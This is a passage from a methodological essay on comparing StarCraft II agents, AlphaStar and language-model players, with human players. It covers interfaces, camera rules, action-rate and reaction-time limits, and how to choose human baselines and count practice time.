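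AlphaStar could also select any set of its own units anywhere on the map. People have a weaker version of this in *control groups*, which let a player store selected units under a number key and select them again from anywhere by pressing it. This works well for an army or a row of Barracks, but it doesn't help with a single worker at another base that the player never put in a group.

AlphaStar's developers measured the effect of the camera on agents trained only to imitate human games. Against the built-in AI's level 7, the agent without a camera won 96% of its games and the agent with one won 87%. The test used only Protoss against Protoss matches on one map, and the agents had no reinforcement learning, so the camera's effect on the final AlphaStar could have been larger or smaller.

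### Was the camera real?

*Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) calls AlphaStar's camera a "fake camera". Liu had built a small reproduction of AlphaStar and studied 90 AlphaStar replays. One of Liu's complaints is that the camera restricted only what AlphaStar knew about the enemy. AlphaStar could read the health of all its own units and give them orders no matter where the camera was pointing.

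AlphaStar also needed fewer actions to move the camera. It jumped straight to a new place, while many people scroll by pushing the mouse against the edge of the screen, and each scroll counts as an action. In AlphaStar's Protoss games, 68% of its actions did something other than move the camera, compared with 50% for its human opponents. AlphaStar also made more effective actions in total (a count that leaves out redundant clicks), so it had about 124 non-camera actions a minute, compared with 78 for its opponents. Part of this gap comes from human habit, because people can also jump by clicking on the minimap.

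Liu's main objection is that SC2LE had set the task of playing through human-style controls, and that AlphaStar solved an easier one. Take a Protoss player who wants to place a building at the start of the game. With human-style actions, an agent has to move the camera, select a worker and place the building. Liu counts five types of action and 65,536 possible target points at each of the three steps, which gives

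$$(5 \times 65{,}536)^3 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{16}$$

possible sequences. The raw interface needs one action, with four types, 64 units and 65,536 targets, or about 17 million possibilities. That is two billion times fewer.

The ratio depends on the resolution, and it drops to about 500,000 with 64 by 64 layers for the human-style agent. It also applies to an agent that searches at random, whereas AlphaStar first learned from human replays which actions were worth trying. Liu's training runs on this small task still support the objection, because the agent with raw controls improved while the agent with human-style controls did not.

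Vinyals and colleagues had already acknowledged the extra abilities in the AlphaStar paper. They wrote that the agent didn't seem to exploit them in practice, because it had learned from people, who don't have them. Their evidence is a statement by Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who advised them. He found AlphaStar's play "very fair" and said that it didn't always catch everything when he attacked in several places at once.

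Wünsch was on the team and is an author of the paper, and the statement is an impression rather than a count. DeepMind published the replays of AlphaStar's ladder games, so researchers could compare how often AlphaStar and its opponents gave orders to units outside their cameras. Liu's figures on camera movement don't settle this point, because they concern a different advantage. Even if AlphaStar never used its extra abilities in a match, the raw interface may still have made the game much easier to learn.

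### Language models that play through text

Most StarCraft II agents built on language models have more help than AlphaStar had. In TextStarCraft II, the environment from *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, the model receives a text summary of resources, units, buildings, work in progress, visible enemies and research. When it orders a Photon Cannon or an attack, scripts choose where the building goes or which enemies the army attacks. The model gets an exact count of its units and buildings without having to look for them, but it doesn't see their positions and has no command for sending eight particular marines to a ramp.

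In the same paper, a small language model trained on records of earlier games played ten games against each of four people. It lost every game to a professional and a grandmaster, won all ten against a newcomer, and won five against a player in the Gold league. The paper concludes that the model plays on a par with Gold players. But a win rate based on ten games has a margin of error of about 32 percentage points either way, and there was only one Gold player. More importantly, the model won its five games with the help of scripts, while the Gold player had to place every building and direct every fight by hand.

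*Orak* gives models 72 high-level commands for the Protoss, including scouting, attacking and retreating with groups of units, and a model issues five at a time. Adding screenshots to the text didn't help any of the three models tested with both. GPT-4o won all four games with text alone and two of four with text and screenshots. Four games are too few to show that the screenshots hurt, but it makes sense that they didn't help, because a model that never chooses a location has little use for a picture of the map.

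One reason for the scripts is that language models take too long to answer. *SwarmBrain* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore has a language model set the strategy for a Zerg army and leaves the units' immediate reactions to fixed rules, while a human player has to do both jobs at once.

Other projects put more detail into the text. In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the model separate sections on its economy, production queue, units, buildings and the enemies in view. A second model then predicts what this text will look like five seconds after a proposed order, and the first model can revise the order. A human player has to make that forecast mentally. In one case, the prediction showed that a Supply Depot would use up most of the minerals though there was still plenty of room for more units, so the agent trained a worker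 instead.

Even with a more detailed text description, a language model has to work out from a list of coordinates that Zerglings have surrounded a marine, while a person looking at the screen sees it at a glance. Shen and colleagues list neighbouring units together because, they note, language models struggle to work out units' relative positions from text.

Li, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-PySC2*, measured how much the ready-made commands contribute. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, play full games against the built-in AI in three ways. In the first, it used simple commands to direct the whole army and to order buildings without choosing where to put them. In the second, it controlled groups of units in detail, including their movements, targets and special abilities. In the third, it kept the simple army commands but had to choose coordinates for each building. The table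 gives its win rates over 12 games at each level.

| What the model did itself | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made commands only | 100% | 100% | 92% | 50% | 42% | 8% | 0% |
| Detailed unit control | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Placing buildings | 75% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At level 3 the same model won 11 of 12 games with ready-made commands and none with either of the harder versions. When it had to place buildings, it often chose dangerous or impossible spots. The harder versions also split the work among more copies of the model that had to message each other, so poor coordination may explain part of the drop. Current models would probably do better in all three rows. But a person always plays with both kinds of difficulty, so a result from the first row is weak evidence of how the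 model would do in the game people play.

Two language-model systems with the same commands may still have different tasks. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* compares its agent, EpicStar, with the older TextStarCraft II agent. The researchers kept the commands but removed some of the fixed routines behind "attack" and "defend", and they copied the older agent's win rates from its own paper. EpicStar also stores moments from five games that a rule-based bot won. It repeats what the bot did in similar situations and uses the language model's ideas only when the stored games suggest no action, so its wins are partly due to the bot.

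*TextCraft* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by replacing StarCraft II, which Blizzard designed for human eyes and hands, with a strategy game on a grid of 32 by 32 cells. A model reads the map as text and gives orders to its own workers and soldiers without scripted tactics. To check that models could read the map, the researchers gave nine of them a 200-question quiz about real positions. All nine got 96 to 100% right, so poor reading can't explain why the best of them won 96 of its 100 games and the worst won 4. The game suits comparisons between language models, but a person who had to play from the same text would be at a disadvantage.

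### What a study should report about its interface

DeepMind's first announcement of AlphaStar, in January 2019, mentioned the "raw interface". According to Liu, outsiders couldn't tell what this meant, because the public version of PySC2 offered no raw actions until that September. Liu proposes including a task's conditions in its name. The name of AlphaStar's 2019 task would list the raw interface, human data used in three ways, up to 180 effective actions a minute, a virtual camera and perfect precision.

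A label like this makes it easy to see that two results come from different tasks, but it has no place for scripts or text summaries. A fuller report would cover these points:

- *What the agent receives.* This includes the format, the resolution, the part of the map it covers, and any sound or alerts.
- *What each side gets for free.* For AlphaStar, the report would mention attack cooldowns and the health of its own units off camera. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, list human limits that game-playing programs often lack, and their headings make a good checklist: vision, hearing, memory, attention and reaction time.
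- *Who makes each decision.* For a typical command, the report should state whether the agent, a script or the game chooses the units, the target and the location. It should also give the number of commands and say whether the program masks unavailable ones.
- *How well the scripts play alone.* Researchers can run the same scripts with randomly chosen commands. If these win 30% of games, a model that wins 50% has contributed less than its score suggests.
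- *Results with each aid switched on and off.* The tests of AlphaStar's camera and of ready-made commands for GPT-4o-mini are examples.
- *Whether each side can use its interface.* People can play from the agent's view, as the SC2LE team did, and a language model can answer questions about the text it receives.

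## Matching speed and precision

Two players with the same view and commands can still differ in how quickly and precisely they give orders. In StarCraft II, a player with the smaller army often wins a fight by controlling it better. To compare decisions, researchers therefore have to limit the agent's speed and precision to human levels. Matching actions per minute doesn't achieve this, as AlphaStar's first games against professionals showed.

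### Counting actions

Actions per minute (APM) includes useless commands. Effective actions per minute (EPM) leaves out commands that are invalid or only repeat earlier ones. Suppose that in one minute a player gives 40 different orders, clicks another 30 times on a spot where the army is already heading, and switches 80 times between two control groups without ordering anything. This player would have an APM of 150 and an EPM of about 40.

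In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) played the built-in AI once normally and once with as many pointless commands as he could fit in outside the fights. His actions per minute (APM) rose from 50 to 130, and he thought the two games went about equally well.

Human players with higher APM tend to be more skilled. Peters, Esfandiari and West, in *Characterizing Human vs Machine Gameplay in StarCraft II*, analysed 45,834 ladder replays and found an average of 90 APM and a correlation of 0.65 between APM and MMR. They think speed is mostly a result of skill, not a cause of it. One player in Platinum, well below the top leagues, averaged 1,064 APM.

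The link between speed and rating is much weaker among bots than among people. In 798 games between bots written by enthusiasts, the average was 3,465 actions per minute (APM), almost 40 times the human figure, but the correlation between APM and the bots' ratings was only 0.15. Clicking faster doesn't make up for poor plans, though it might still help a bot with decent plans beat a person.

EPM is the better measure, but it ignores precision. Rescuing one wounded marine from a battle and telling the whole army to walk forward both count as one effective action.

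### Ten wins and a loss

DeepMind held AlphaStar's first matches against professionals in private. Each match had five games, all Protoss against Protoss on a single map. On 12 December 2018 AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. TLO normally plays Zerg, so he was below his best, though DeepMind still rated him a grandmaster with Protoss. A week later, after more training, AlphaStar beat MaNa 5–0. This was the stronger result, because MaNa specialises in Protoss and DeepMind counted him among the world's ten best Protoss players.

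"AlphaStar" was a group of agents. DeepMind picked the strongest agents from its training league, and according to Korzekwa, the two professionals faced 11 different ones in 11 games, so a weakness that MaNa noticed in one game might not have been there in the next.

DeepMind withheld the results until 24 January 2019 (Newcomb, 2019, *Have Hope, Humanity*), when it announced them in a live broadcast. During the broadcast, MaNa played one more game, against a new version of AlphaStar that, unlike the December agents, had to move a camera. He found a way of harassing the agent that it kept handling badly, and he won.

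Korzekwa gives three possible reasons for the loss.

1. *The camera was too much for the agent.* It seemed worse than the December agents at dealing with events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to split its army. It also had to remember what was happening elsewhere, which the December agents could simply look up.
2. *The agent needed more training.* It had trained for seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. The agents that beat TLO had also trained for about half as long, and in DeepMind's internal games they lost to MaNa's December opponents 94% of the time.
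3. *AlphaStar had the weakness all along.* MaNa may simply have needed five games to find out how to exploit it. The agents learned only from tactics that other agents used, so they may never have met this kind of harassment.

Korzekwa favours the camera and the short training as explanations but finds the old weakness hard to dismiss. Later in 2019, players published replays of games they believed were against AlphaStar. These showed similar mistakes, such as the agent walling itself into its own base or sticking with a plan that was plainly failing.

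DeepMind's internal ratings, which came from games against other programs, also support this. After seven days of training, a camera agent was almost as strong as one without a camera and scored above 7,000 MMR, well above DeepMind's estimate for MaNa. If the ratings reflected the agent's general strength, it should have won, and MaNa must have found a weakness that the other programs hadn't.

The match can't show why the agent lost, because the camera, the training time and MaNa's experience all changed at once, and any of them could explain the loss. The loss may also have been chance. An agent that beats MaNa in 80% of games wins five in a row about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$) and loses any single game one time in five. To separate the explanations, DeepMind would have had to train agents with and without the camera for both seven and fourteen days, and have MaNa try the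 same harassment on all four kinds over many games.

### Why the average misleads

After the broadcast, players argued about whether AlphaStar had won by clicking faster. DeepMind reported that its agents averaged 277 actions per minute in the ten December games, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds on average to react. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not through its click rate, reactions or view of the map.

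Five days after publishing TLO's figure of 678 actions per minute, DeepMind added a note explaining that he used rapid-fire hotkeys, which repeat a command while the player holds down a key. DeepMind also acknowledged in the note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

Korzekwa looked at what the players were doing when they were fastest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) and MaNa 270. Over their busiest five seconds, AlphaStar reached 495 APM and MaNa 615. MaNa reached his peak early in the game, when little was happening, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building. Peters and colleagues cite interviews in which players describe this kind of activity as a warm-up. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game, while moving units around dangerous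 spots, concentrating fire on the weakest enemies, lifting others off the ground with a special ability, and still giving a few orders at home.

Korzekwa compared speeds in combat only. He asked users of a StarCraft forum to name exceptionally fast professionals and found 51 tournament replays with at least one of them. He used 15, leaving out replays that were too old to open, those that repeated a player, map or pairing of races, and some he didn't get to. He used Scelight, a replay analysis program, to find each player's three highest peaks in speed, measured in five-second slices. He then watched each peak in the game to decide whether the player was mainly fighting, and added two to four more slices of combat per player. He did the same for AlphaStar's five December games against MaNa.

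| | APM over five seconds | Actions in those five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' usual peaks outside combat | 550–600 | 46–50 |
| Professionals' usual peaks in combat | 200–350 | 17–29 |
| Lowest combat peak of a professional who won | 215 | 18 |
| AlphaStar's lowest combat peak in a win over MaNa | just under 500 | about 41 |

AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM in 14 five-second periods of combat, and more than 500 in six of them. Some professionals seemed to go above 350 in combat, but in the fastest cases they were also training units or clicking repeatedly on the same spot. Korzekwa wasn't confident that any human player had passed 400 to 450 with combat orders alone. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match.

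He acknowledges several weaknesses in this method. The forum users may have missed faster players. He isn't an expert and decided by eye what counted as combat. Scelight's event times seemed to be off by a few seconds, a large error for five-second slices. The program also left out some actions, such as camera movements, and he hadn't checked exactly which. The choice of five seconds was somewhat arbitrary too. A player who gives 20 orders in one second and none in the next four averages 240 APM over the slice, which looks ordinary, but 1,200 APM over the first second, which no person could manage with precise clicks.

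Two of these problems probably don't hurt his conclusion much. He was looking for unusually fast people, so his human figures should be too high if anything. The gap between 350 and 500 is also wide enough that it would remain if a few slices were in the wrong category. It would still be good to repeat the analysis with more replays and a strong player judging the fights.

Other counts differ a lot from Korzekwa's. The forum post *Did AlphaStar just click faster?* summarises an analysis that put AlphaStar above 1,000 APM for five-second periods and claimed that the fastest people can't hold 500 for more than a second or two. The difference may be partly because the game's own counter gives some commands more weight than others, so the APM for the same five seconds can depend on which program counts it. A study should state which program it used.

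A former grandmaster, replying to the LessWrong version of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought the whole argument was misguided because skill at StarCraft is simply the ability to work out the right actions very quickly, and AlphaStar had beaten people fairly. This is partly right, since a professional sees in an instant what a beginner needs seconds to work out, and a test that removed this advantage would no longer test StarCraft. But working out which ten units to save is a different ability from clicking on all ten in a second.

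### Limits on the agent

The simplest remedy is to let the agent act only at fixed intervals. Agents in the 2017 SC2LE experiments acted once every eight game frames, which is 2.8 actions a second, or 168 a minute, at 22.4 frames per second. Such an agent cannot act in bursts, so it gets 14 actions in a five-second fight, fewer than any winning professional's combat peak in Korzekwa's sample. In quiet periods it has more actions than it needs. Because PySC2's actions are compound, 168 of them may also accomplish more than 168 of a person's.

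A cap on total actions lets the agent choose when to act. DeepMind had already capped the December agents at 600 APM over any five seconds and 300 over any minute, basing both limits on human play. The agents could therefore act slowly most of the time and then take 50 actions in five seconds of battle. Human players also reached such peaks, but mostly through harmless actions like those MaNa made with his workers.

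For the 2019 version that played on the ladder, Vinyals and colleagues allowed at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five-second window. The limit equals 264 actions a minute and is less than half the old five-second limit. It falls within the range of 200 to 350 a minute that Korzekwa found for professionals in combat, though he and DeepMind count some commands differently. Because the limit applies to every five-second window, the agent can't carry unused actions over from a quiet minute. It could still, in principle, use all 22 within about a second.

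The APM that the game itself measured in these matches was lower for AlphaStar than for the people, especially at the top end:

| Race | Player | Average APM | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 200 | 554 | 755 |
| | People | 260 | 789 | 890 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 205 | 537 | 621 |
| | People | 234 | 907 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 259 | 823 | 1,192 |
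| | People | 317 | 1,663 | 4,199 |

AlphaStar's figures can exceed 264 because the game counts actions differently from DeepMind's limiter, and Vinyals and colleagues note that converting between the two is hard. The human maximum of 4,199 almost certainly comes from somebody holding down a key. Like the December averages, the table doesn't separate fights from everything else. Korzekwa found somewhat better evidence in replays that players believed were from AlphaStar's ladder games, where APM peaked at no more than 380, outside combat. He analysed these replays less carefully than the December games, but the drop in peak APM is a change in the right direction.

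A slower agent can still use its actions better than a person. Peters and colleagues found that no program they studied, including AlphaStar, used control groups, whereas people spend part of their APM selecting units. In *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans*, Madan (2020) describes watching AlphaStar move its camera to a group of units, give a single order and move away again within seconds, while a person has to look around first when viewing a new area.

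#### Reaction time

AlphaStar also had two delays. About 110 milliseconds passed between AlphaStar observing something and the game carrying out its response. With each action, the agent chose how long to wait before observing the game again, an average of 370 milliseconds.

If every wait lasted exactly 370 milliseconds, the agent's reaction time would average about 295 milliseconds, and 480, the sum of these numbers, would be the worst case. An attack would begin at a random point during a wait, so the agent would notice it after 185 milliseconds on average and respond about 110 milliseconds later. Uneven waits with the same mean make the average reaction time longer, because an attack is more likely to begin during a long wait. If half the waits lasted 100 milliseconds and half 640, the average would be about 395 milliseconds.

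However, the agent chooses how long to wait between looks, so it can look more often during a fight than while its workers are mining. An average over the whole game could hide this, just as average APM hid the December bursts. A study meant to match reaction times should report the delays in combat separately.

Researchers working on other games have added delays on purpose. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024), the agents for the team game Honor of Kings averaged 80.5 APM, almost the same as top professionals' 80.3. Matching APM evidently wasn't enough, because the researchers still raised the agents' total delay from 193 to 320 milliseconds to bring them down to the level of strong human players.

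In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh et al. (2019) delayed their agents by 230 milliseconds on average, the typical reaction time of professionals in that game, Blade & Soul. Against professionals, their balanced agent won 5 of 12 games, their defensive agent 5 of 10 and their aggressive agent 11 of 12. The delay doesn't make an agent tire, though, and in interviews the players said the aggressive agent won partly because people need short breaks between exchanges and it never gave them one.

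### How much does the agent depend on its speed?

Even with a well-chosen limit, it is still unclear how much of the agent's success comes from speed. Researchers can find out by varying the limit and comparing the results. They can either train a new agent under each limit or impose the limits on an agent that is already trained, and the two methods can give different answers.

Vinyals and colleagues trained new agents under different action limits, using a reduced version of AlphaStar's training on one map with only Protoss against Protoss. The normal limit is equivalent to 264 actions a minute, and they tried limits from zero to twice that, as well as no limit. Agents with lower limits than normal were significantly weaker, as expected, but agents with higher limits were also weaker. The researchers suggest that a fast agent may spend its training perfecting the control of single units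 and learn fewer strategies.

This result supports a speed limit for reasons other than fairness. It doesn't show that extra speed is useless against people, because the test opponents were programs. The faster agents also had the same amount of training as the others, and might have caught up if they had trained longer. In a separate test, the limit made no difference to an agent that had only imitated human replays, presumably because the players it learned from rarely needed to exceed it.

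Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, handicapped trained agents instead. Their agents played Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena, where two teams try to steal each other's flag and players "tag" opponents with a gadget to send them back to their base. The agents hit with 80% of their tags and people with 48%. The researchers made the agents miss more often, without retraining them, and had them play a team of scripted bots. The agents won less often as their aim got worse. With aim as poor as a person's, they still won more often than people did, but their average lead in flags was about the same.

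The researchers also slowed the agents' tagging. The agents normally took 233 milliseconds to make a successful tag, while people took 627 on average. Slowing the agents to an average of up to 375 milliseconds made no difference to their win rate, but at 448 it fell to 85%. The published results for slower tagging stop just after the win rate began to fall, well before the agents were as slow as people.

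A similar test would be easy to run in StarCraft II. Researchers could take a finished agent, shift each of its clicks by a small random distance, make it sometimes select the wrong unit, and gradually lower its limit on actions per five seconds. If it won 80% of its games normally and 75% with human-like errors and a limit of 25 actions, its success would depend little on speed and precision. If it dropped to 30%, most of its advantage would come from them. Both drops would be somewhat too large, because the agent would have had no chance to adapt. Retraining it under the same handicap would show how much of the loss it can recover, for example by finding strategies that need less clicking.

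### Helping the people instead

Madan argues that a person and a program with the same number of actions per minute (APM) aren't equally able, because people waste many of their actions and programs don't. His main example is from the MaNa match. AlphaStar attacked with a large group of Stalkers, Protoss walkers that can teleport a short distance, and moved each damaged one to the back just before it died. People do this too, but can't time and aim it as well.

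One of his proposals is to limit agents to the abilities of expert players, as AlphaStar's developers tried to do. The other is to give people better tools. Enthusiasts already use such tools to slow down old console games and plan their button presses frame by frame. In the Atari game Seaquest, the human tester in a DeepMind study scored 20,182 points. The best recorded score by an unassisted player was 276,510, and a player using such tools reached the maximum of 999,999.

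An assisted StarCraft II player would have time to save every Stalker, so a loss to an agent would be better evidence of how good the player's plans were. But Madan's proposal suits old console games better than StarCraft II. Those games have no mouse, so slowing them down removes almost all of the mechanical problem, while a StarCraft II player still has to click on small moving units. Slowing the game also gives the player more time to think, and at a quarter of normal speed a ten-minute game takes 40 minutes. If a professional loses to an agent unassisted but wins in slow motion, either the easier clicking or the extra thinking time could be the reason. Letting the player slow down only the fights would help, though planning a fight also takes thought.

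### When the program is too slow

Current language models have the opposite problem and act too slowly. In Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI played 171 matches of StarCraft: Brood War against each other, giving orders themselves while the game ran. The ten best systems averaged between 8.0 and 25.7 actions a minute. Swerdlow judged that none of them played above beginner level and that a beginner with a simple early attack would have beaten them all.

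Older models played as if the game would pause while they reasoned, and their opponents destroyed them in the meantime. One effective tactic was to send a single worker to attack the enemy's workers, because the other model often took dozens of seconds to respond. In one game, a Grok 4.6 model produced 11,138 tokens of reasoning (a token is a short piece of text) but only six batches of commands in 43 minutes, and it never built a fighting unit.

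Yet APM and games won were barely correlated across the ten systems (about −0.14). OpenAI's Astra model, which led the table, won all 18 of its games at very high reasoning effort with 12.6 APM. At low effort it won 14 of 18 with 25.7 APM. Another OpenAI model, 5.6 Sol, did worst at its slowest setting, which had the highest reasoning effort. Swerdlow also saw many mistakes that faster play wouldn't have fixed, such as sending soldiers into a defended base one at a time.

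Models that control a computer through screenshots would have an even harder time. They typically receive one image every three to five seconds, according to Li and Shi's *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (2026). That interval spans 67 to 112 frames of StarCraft II, long enough for a model to lose a group of marines without seeing the attack. Li and Shi address this by giving the model extra images and descriptions of what happened between screenshots. This helps with videos and meetings, but it adds delay, which can cancel out the benefit in games.

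#### Pausing the game

Pausing the game while the model thinks, as *Orak* does, would remove the delay and leave the rules, map and opponent unchanged, but it would change the task. The normal game continues while a player decides, so a good order given ten seconds late may be worse than a mediocre one given immediately. Playing in real time therefore includes knowing when to stop thinking. Swerdlow found newer models noticeably better at this, and pausing the game would hide the improvement.

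A model that acts every eight frames makes 1,680 decisions in a ten-minute game. If the game pauses for five seconds at each decision, the model has two hours and twenty minutes to think, while a person playing normally has ten minutes. If the model beat a Gold player under these conditions, that would show it can find good moves when given fourteen times as long. The fair opponent would be a person allowed to pause as often, which is close to Madan's assisted player.

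Pausing is still useful for finding out why a model loses. If it wins 10% of its games in real time and 60% with pauses, slowness is its main problem. If it wins 10% both ways, its main problem is poor play, and making it faster won't help much. The second outcome is quite possible, since Li and Shi cite tests on other games in which models completed less than a tenth of the tasks even though the game waited for them. The results should include both win rates, but only the real-time one is comparable to the score of a person who played without pauses.

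## Choosing the people and counting each side's practice

Even when both sides have the same view, controls and speed, "human level" has no clear meaning unless a study specifies which humans it used for comparison. In the mini-game *DefeatRoaches*, the novice tested by Vinyals and colleagues averaged 41 points and the grandmaster 215. Their trained agents averaged about 100, more than twice the novice's score and less than half the grandmaster's.

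Larger groups don't remove the problem. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents and college students 20 newly invented text games, with 21 to 30 students per game. On a common scale, the best attempt of the top student in each game averaged 84.3, slightly ahead of the best agents at 80 to 82. The best attempts of the top five students in each game averaged 75.1, below those agents. Using the 84.3 figure also slightly favors people, because it takes the ablest or luckiest of about 25 players in every game, while an agent's score is an average over three runs.

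### One expert, the ladder or recruited players

Testing one or two people is quick, and a grandmaster's score shows roughly what a very good player can achieve. But so few scores can't show how much players at the same level vary. In *BuildMarines*, SC2LE's novice scored slightly higher than the grandmaster, 138 to 133, which could be due to practice, a better plan or chance.

The ladder offers tens of thousands of motivated players whom Blizzard has already ranked, but these are people who like StarCraft II enough to keep playing it. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of these enthusiasts, and the comparison excludes people who gave up after a weekend.

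Samples from the ladder can also differ more than they seem to. The 800,000 games that came with SC2LE had an average MMR of 3,789, yet in AlphaStar's training data, from about two years later, players above 3,500 were in the top 22%. This is probably partly because strong players play more, so they appear more often in a sample of games than in a sample of players. Ratings may also have shifted in between.

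Relying on volunteers adds another bias. For *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool*, Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013) recruited StarCraft II players through gaming communities and social media and analysed one game from each. Of the 3,305 volunteers they kept, 5% were in Bronze, the lowest league, and 19% were in Masters, although Bronze held 20% of ladder players and Masters held 2%. To estimate the ladder's average from this sample, a researcher would have to weight each Bronze player by about four and each Masters player by about a tenth.

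The volunteers' median age was 21, and 99% of them were men. Age matters because, according to *Over the Hill at 24*, StarCraft II players' reactions begin to slow in early adulthood.

Researchers can avoid guessing how much people have practised by recruiting beginners and counting every hour they play. In *Association between real-time strategy video game learning outcomes*, Lewandowska, Jakubowska and colleagues (2022) trained 22 people with little or no real-time strategy experience for about 30 hours each and forbade them to play elsewhere. A coach taught them the basics, and then each played about 90 matches against the built-in AI, which got harder or easier depending on their results. The training took about 660 hours of laboratory time. The participants were probably still weak by ladder standards, since even the Bronze players in the 2013 study reported 200 hours of experience on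 average.

### How many people and how many attempts

Scores vary because people differ from each other and because the same person does better on some attempts than on others. If the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is $\sigma_p$ between people and $\sigma_a$ between one person's attempts, the average of $n$ people with $k$ attempts each has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{nk}}.$$

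Suppose that people differ by 20 points in a mini-game and one person's attempts by 10. The margin of error, taken as two standard errors, is then:

| People | Attempts each | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | ±40 points |
| 25 | 5 | ±8.2 points |
| 25 | 50 | ±8.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | ±4.1 points |

Testing four times as many people halves the margin of error, while giving each person ten times as many attempts barely reduces it. A study that compares two groups needs about $16(\sigma_p/d)^2$ people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ points. Here, that means 16 people per group to detect a difference of 20 points and 64 to detect a difference of 10. Five attempts per person are enough here, but a win-or-lose game needs more because a single result gives so little information.

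For agents, separate training runs take the place of people. Two runs of the same algorithm can reach very different scores because they start from different random numbers, so a thousand test games with one trained agent measure that agent, not the algorithm. For each SC2LE algorithm, Vinyals and colleagues published the average score of the best of its 100 runs, which is like reporting only the best of 100 novices.

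### Practice in one unit

The easiest unit to compare is time in the game at the speed people play it. Each SC2LE training run lasted 600 million agent steps of eight frames, and the game runs at 22.4 frames a second, so one run is

$$\frac{600{,}000{,}000 \times 8}{22.4 \times 86{,}400 \times 365} \approx 6.8 \text{ years}$$

of continuous play on a single mini-game. All 100 runs of one algorithm add up to about 680 years. A person who tries a two-minute mini-game ten times has practised for 20 minutes, and one training run is almost 180,000 times as long. The speed has to be part of the report, because at the game's "normal" setting of 16 frames a second the same run would be 9.5 years.

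Counting decisions gives a similar answer. At 150 actions a minute, the person makes 3,000 in those 20 minutes, compared with the agent's 600 million. Calendar time gives a very different answer. A single processor thread simulates *CollectMineralShards* at up to 2,000 frames a second, so 64 threads could get through 6.8 years of it in about 10 hours. *Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, as a much faster learner than human champions because it took days and they took years, but it played far more games than any person could. Calendar time matters to someone who needs a working agent by next week, while game time measures how much a learner gets out of each hour of experience.

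It is less clear what counts as practice for people. Thompson, O'Camb and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport*, collected the replay files that StarCraft II players had saved on their own computers. The files held 117,978 games, including team games and matches against chosen opponents, of which 81,655 were one-against-one games from Blizzard's matchmaking. The larger count predicted performance better, so team games seem to be practice for one-against-one play.

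### What people know before they start

Someone who plays a mini-game for 20 minutes has also had years of other practice. The volunteers in the 2013 study had played the original StarCraft for about four years on average. Canaan and colleagues ask whether time spent on closely related games should count as experience, and the answer isn't clear even for StarCraft and its sequel. Among 93 players in the 2023 study, years spent on the original game didn't reliably predict how well they played their first games of StarCraft II.

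General knowledge, such as what a building called "Barracks" is probably for, is even harder to count. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) gives two estimates that suggest how much such knowledge matters. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game slowed down to three frames a second, a person scored about 20 after a few attempts. By extrapolation, even an infinitely large network would need 18 million interactions to match that score, about 10,000 times as many as the person. For the complex team game Dota 2, the paper crudely estimates that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to match such a network after 5 billion interactions, which would make people only 100 to 1,000 times as efficient at learning.

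The Dota 2 comparison may be fairer, partly because the agent received structured data instead of pixels and didn't have to learn to interpret images first. Some of the gap in StarPilot therefore probably comes from what people already knew about pictures and dodging bullets.

Researchers can't subtract this knowledge, but they can make it less useful. Li and colleagues wrote games whose rules contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Similarly, a researcher could use StarCraft II's map editor to give familiar units unfamiliar abilities. This precaution is also needed when testing language models, because their training data includes text about StarCraft.

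### AlphaStar's head start

AlphaStar's training shows how unequal the experience and knowledge of people and agents can become. It began with *imitation*, also called supervised learning. The network gave a probability for each possible action in a situation from a human replay, and training raised the probability of the action the person had taken. At ten minutes per game, the 971,000 replays contain about 18 years of play, which would take a person 55 years to watch at eight hours a day. Vinyals and colleagues trained the network further on 16,000 winning games by players above 6,200 MMR. Before any reinforcement learning, the network already ranked above 84% of the people on the ladder.

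*League training* came next. An agent that only plays against its latest self can go round in circles, learning a strategy that beats its last one and then another that beats that, without becoming harder to beat overall. To prevent this, the developers kept frozen copies of earlier agents in a pool, the league, and had the agents in training play against them. Twelve agents trained at the same time:

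- Three *main agents*, one for each race, played against themselves and against old copies, mostly the ones that still beat them.
- Three *main exploiters* trained to beat the current main agents and so exposed their weaknesses.
- Six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that would beat the whole league.

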